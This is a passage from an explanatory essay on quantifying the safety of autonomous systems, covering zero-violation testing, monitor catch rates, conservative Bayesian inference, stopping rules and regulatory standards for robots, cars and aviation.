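The result is an upper limit, and the policy may do far better. The operator can also work backwards from a tolerable level of harm. At 10,000 runs a day, the robots make 3.65 million runs a year. To allow at most one uncaught violation a year on average, the operator needs a per-run violation probability below 2.7 in a million, which takes about 1.1 million clean runs to demonstrate. Without the monitor, it takes 11 million. An average of one uncaught violation a year still means a 63% chance of at least one in any given year.

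The calculation assumes that violations are as frequent in simulated runs as in real ones. If wet floors double the real robot's violation probability and the simulator leaves them out, the correct daily limit is twice the calculated one. Testing the real robot 300 times without a violation would only show that the probability is below 1%. That is 100 times the simulated limit of one in 10,000, so the evidence for the lower figure comes almost entirely from the simulator.

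The runs must also be independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make claims dangerously optimistic.

### How much a monitor helps

The 30,000 clean runs contain no violations, so they provide no evidence that the monitor catches 90% of violations. The tester has to get violations from somewhere else, such as earlier versions of the policy. If the monitor catches 29 out of 29, its catch rate is at least 90% at 95% confidence, but only for violations like those 29. The limit of 0.1 a day depends on two 95% limits, so it holds with at least 90% confidence.

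Measuring the catch rate in real use is harder because the monitor's interventions change what happens. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Determining that means reconstructing what would have happened if the vehicle hadn't braked, which usually requires a simulator.

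Salako and Muhammad also give a made-up example in which a car's monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would be equally consistent with four missed hazards or none. They find that a log with so little detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it conservatively.

The 90% figure also assumes that the causes of violations don't disable the monitor. Suppose the policy and the monitor share a camera, and 20% of violations happen because glare blinds it. If the monitor catches 90% of the rest, it misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% of violations, so the limit is 0.28 a day instead of 0.1.

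Separate equipment doesn't guarantee independence. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A monitor that is itself a neural network may therefore fail on the same scenes as the policy.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a way to reduce this problem, which is to make the monitor so simple that it may have no faults at all. A monitor either has a fault or doesn't, whatever input arrives. Multiplying the probability that the policy fails by the probability that the monitor has any fault therefore gives an upper limit on the probability that both fail. Shared causes, such as a misunderstood requirement, need a separate term C:

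probability of system failure ≈ C + (1 − C) × P(policy fails) × P(monitor has a fault)

If both probabilities are one in 1,000, their product is one in a million. But British nuclear assessors don't accept a claim that C, the probability of failure from shared causes, is below one in 100,000. If C is one in 100,000, the total is 1.1 in 100,000, and shared causes account for about nine tenths of it.

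### Why an average over rules can mislead

Most robots have to obey several safety rules, and a developer may report one average violation rate for all of them. The table shows violations per 10,000 runs for two invented policies.

| Rule | Cost per violation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't block an aisle | $10 | 50 | 20 |
| Don't scrape a shelf | $500 | 9 | 8 |
| Don't hit a person | $1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
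| Total violations | | 59.1 | 30 |
| Expected cost | | $105,000 | $2,004,200 |

Policy B has about half as many violations as policy A, but its expected cost is 19 times as high. An operator who doesn't want to put a price on injuries can set a separate limit for each rule instead.

The most harmful violations need the longest tests. After 30,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of hitting a person is one in 10,000, so these collisions alone could have an expected cost of up to $1 million per 10,000 runs. Lowering that limit to $10,000 takes 3 million clean runs. The aisle rule needs fewer than 30,000.

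The same weighting applies to situations. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) multiplies the likelihood of each critical scenario, such as a burst tyre, by the probability that the software fails in it and the harm the failure would cause, then adds up the results. Testers can therefore simulate burst tyres often without overstating the risk.

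### Combining tests with other evidence

An assessor may have reasons to trust a policy before testing it, such as a proof that covers part of the input region. Bayes' theorem combines these reasons with the test results. Suppose the assessor gives a 50% probability that the policy never violates its rule, and otherwise expects it to do so in one run in 10,000. A policy of the second kind gets through 10,000 runs without a violation with probability 0.9999^10,000, or 37%. After 10,000 clean runs, then,

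P(never violates) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37) = 73%

After 30,000 clean runs, it is 95%. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the probability of having no faults to predict future operation. If that probability is now c and a faulty system fails with probability p per run,

P(next n runs are clean) = c + (1 − c) × (1 − p)^n

With c = 73%, the next 10,000 runs are clean with probability 83%. This probability never falls below c, however large n gets. This matters for aircraft because a fleet makes far more flights than any test programme. Rushby and colleagues contrast perhaps 1,000 test flights with the more than 62 million flights the Airbus A320 series had already made.

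### Conservative Bayesian inference

The alternative of one violation in 10,000 runs was an arbitrary choice. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and colleagues have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid such choices. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes updating every prior that fits those beliefs on the test results and reporting the most pessimistic result.

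In the example, the assessor keeps the 50% belief that the policy never violates its rule but makes no assumption about the rate if it does. Write x for the chance that a faulty policy gets through 10,000 clean runs. Then:

P(next 10,000 runs are clean) = (1 + x²) / (1 + x)

If the rate is high, x is near 0, and the clean test has almost ruled out a faulty policy. If the rate is very low, x is near 1, and even a faulty policy will probably stay clean. The worst case is in between, at x = √2 − 1, or a rate of about 0.88 in 10,000. The formula gives 82.8% there, so the probability that the next 10,000 runs are clean is at least 82.8% whatever the rate. An assessor who started with no opinion would put that probability at only about 50%.

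The worst-case chance of no violations falls over longer periods, to 60% for the next 100,000 runs and to the original 50% for an unlimited number. Rushby and colleagues therefore suggest approving an aircraft type in stages, starting with about six months of operation by a small fleet. If there are no failures in that time, the record supports approving a larger fleet for the next six months. In the robot example, 10,000 clean runs in use would bring the record to 20,000, and the same formula would give a worst-case chance of 82.8% that the next 20,000 are also clean. The chance that every stage stays clean is lower, and could approach 50% over many stages.

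No one can believe that a policy never breaks its rule after a verifier has found an input where it does. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a weaker belief, which is that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε with probability θ. They ask how many clean miles show, with 95% probability, that a driverless car's death rate is below a limit p. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise only just above p. The clean miles have to raise the odds in favour of ε to 19 to 1, which takes approximately

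n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Their limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and their goal is a hundred times lower. The car needs 69 million miles without a death if θ is 90%, and 476 million if θ is 10%. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles, calculated without a prior, corresponds to a θ of about 50%.

### Objections to priors

The required mileage also depends heavily on θ. With θ = 94%, the car needs only 18 million miles, and with θ = 95% it needs none, because the assessor already has the required confidence. A manufacturer could therefore avoid tens of millions of miles of testing by choosing a value of θ that is a few percentage points more optimistic.

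Littlewood and Strigini doubt that past success can justify such confidence. If all n systems built with a development method have been good, and the assessor started with no opinion of the method, the probability that the next system is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is about 92%, and only if the new system resembles the old ones. They add that engineers have often made strong claims for particular methods without much evidence.

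Conservative Bayesian inference can make the opposite error once a failure has occurred. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles are needed to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and their method requires 3.88 billion with θ = 90%. They assume that no car can have a death rate below one per 10^15 miles, because of hardware failures such as burst tyres. The worst-case prior assigns this minimum rate to all cars that meet the goal. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so a single death counts heavily against the car. If the assumed minimum were one per 10^12 miles, the requirement would fall to about 2.2 billion miles, but nobody can measure either minimum by driving.

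Zhao and colleagues also warn that no prior is conservative for every question. The worst-case prior for the average failure rate differs from the worst-case prior for a limit on the rate, and using one in place of the other gives overly optimistic results.

How many test miles a new version needs depends on how sure the manufacturer is that it is at least as safe as the old one. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for approval at θ = 90%. If the manufacturer is certain that version B is at least as safe, B needs no miles of its own. If the manufacturer is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million, and at 80%, about 170 million. That is more than A needed because the assessor has no direct belief that B meets the engineering goal. For a retrained neural network, even 80% may be hard to justify.

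When a system moves to a new setting, failure-free scenarios from the old one may add only limited confidence in its safety. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which difficult situations are rarer in the new setting, so it assumes 90% confidence that the system is no less safe there. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, and adding more of them would make little difference.

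### After a violation

A test that allows no violations stops at the first one, and the developer then fixes the fault and tests again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied how long the new test should be. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It had to have a failure probability below one in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to show.

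One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This seems cautious because it gives no credit for earlier success, but Littlewood and Wright object that it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of poor design or careless work. They propose two rules that count all demands since testing began. Both start from a uniform prior and assume that the repair did not improve the software.

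One rule requires 99% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. The other requires a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. The number 46 was chosen so that the initial test is the same length under both rules.

| Failures so far | Total demands, limit on failure probability | Total demands, 46 clean demands ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
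| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the rule based on the failure probability requires 5,635 more clean demands, so repeating the original test would be too lenient. But if it comes on demand 4,602, the same rule requires only 2,033 more. The rule based on future demands always requires a longer test after a failure than before it. After j failures in n demands, the chance that the next m are clean is approximately

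(n / (n + m))^(j + 1)

so each failure adds another factor below 1, and n has to grow to compensate.

Littlewood and Wright prefer this rule because operators care about what will happen in use. Having 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that it is higher, and the limit doesn't indicate how much higher.

Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. This is a serious gap for learned policies, because retraining can change a policy's behaviour in every situation. A developer who retrains after a violation should therefore discard the earlier clean runs but still count the violation. The rule based on future demands in effect does this, because the new test it requires is always longer than a full repeat of the original.

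### What regulators ask for

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions at four safety integrity levels. The table lists the limits for functions that operate continuously or often, and the failure-free hours needed to show with 99% confidence that a function meets each limit.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|
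| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 460 million |

Even the lowest level requires one system to operate for 53 years. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds that the hours count only if the software and its operating conditions stay the same and someone notices every failure. These requirements rule out the method for most software.

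Littlewood and Strigini note that civil aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours doesn't apply to software faults. Regulators instead control how developers write and check the software. Rushby and colleagues report that the aviation standard DO-178C has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical level they list. They argue that software that meets more objectives is more likely to have no faults, and that this likelihood supports a prediction about failures.

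This approach is hard to apply to neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In 2021, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found no published standard specifically for certifying machine learning (*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*). The European aviation regulator EASA had already released initial guidance for systems that assist people. In 2024, it extended the guidance to systems that work in a team with people, but not to more autonomous ones. In November 2025, it began a consultation on formal requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation.

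Rules for driverless cars are further along. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor and report the cars' performance after release.

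The regulations don't set a maximum violation rate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that manufacturers must present a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A violation rate can be part of that argument, along with evidence that the simulator and the monitor work. One of the two new instruments is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) received it in July, and it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months of the official notice.

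The European Union's rules for approving automated vehicles, which the European Commission adopted in 2022, suggest an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council asked for limits based on recent accident data for the area and service in question. It warned that using old national averages could make some services, such as automated parking, less safe.

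Car manufacturers also follow technical standards. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they can control it, much like the calculation for the warehouse robot. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component failing. It includes a stopping rule that *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) writes as

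test distance = −ln(α) / A

where A is the acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour and α is the accepted chance of passing a system that only just reaches that rate. This is the zero-violation formula with distance in place of runs. For a limit of one event per million kilometres and α = 5%, the car must drive 3 million kilometres, and a single event means that it fails the test.

### Guaranteed safe AI

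Some researchers think tests aren't enough for very capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that developers provide a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within that model.

The strongest guarantee the paper describes is a proof that the system never breaks the specification. The paper also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation, so a violation rate can qualify. It treats estimates from sampling as weaker, and tests without any quantitative limit as weaker still. The bounds that Boetius and colleagues compute hold with certainty, so they have the form of a proven limit, but they apply to single decisions and not to a system's effects on the world.

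In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised two objections to relying on proofs. The first is that a proof can contain mistakes, and an assessor who learns that a proof is wrong still doesn't know whether the system fails often or almost never. They expected better tools to reduce this problem. The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Bridge builders can allow for such differences by making a beam stronger than the model requires, but software has no obvious equivalent.

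In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson makes a similar argument against the newer proposals. He doubts that anyone can model the physical world, including people's bodies and behaviour, in enough detail to prove that an AI system won't cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to express its own uncertainty, for example by covering many possible environments. The guarantee then applies more widely, but the proof is harder, and the model may still leave out the real environment.

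The warehouse robot's 30,000 simulated runs have the same weakness, since a simulator is also a model of the world. A proof within that model would remove the sampling error and cover rare events that the runs missed. But if the model has only dry floors, the proof would not show how the robot behaves on a wet one.
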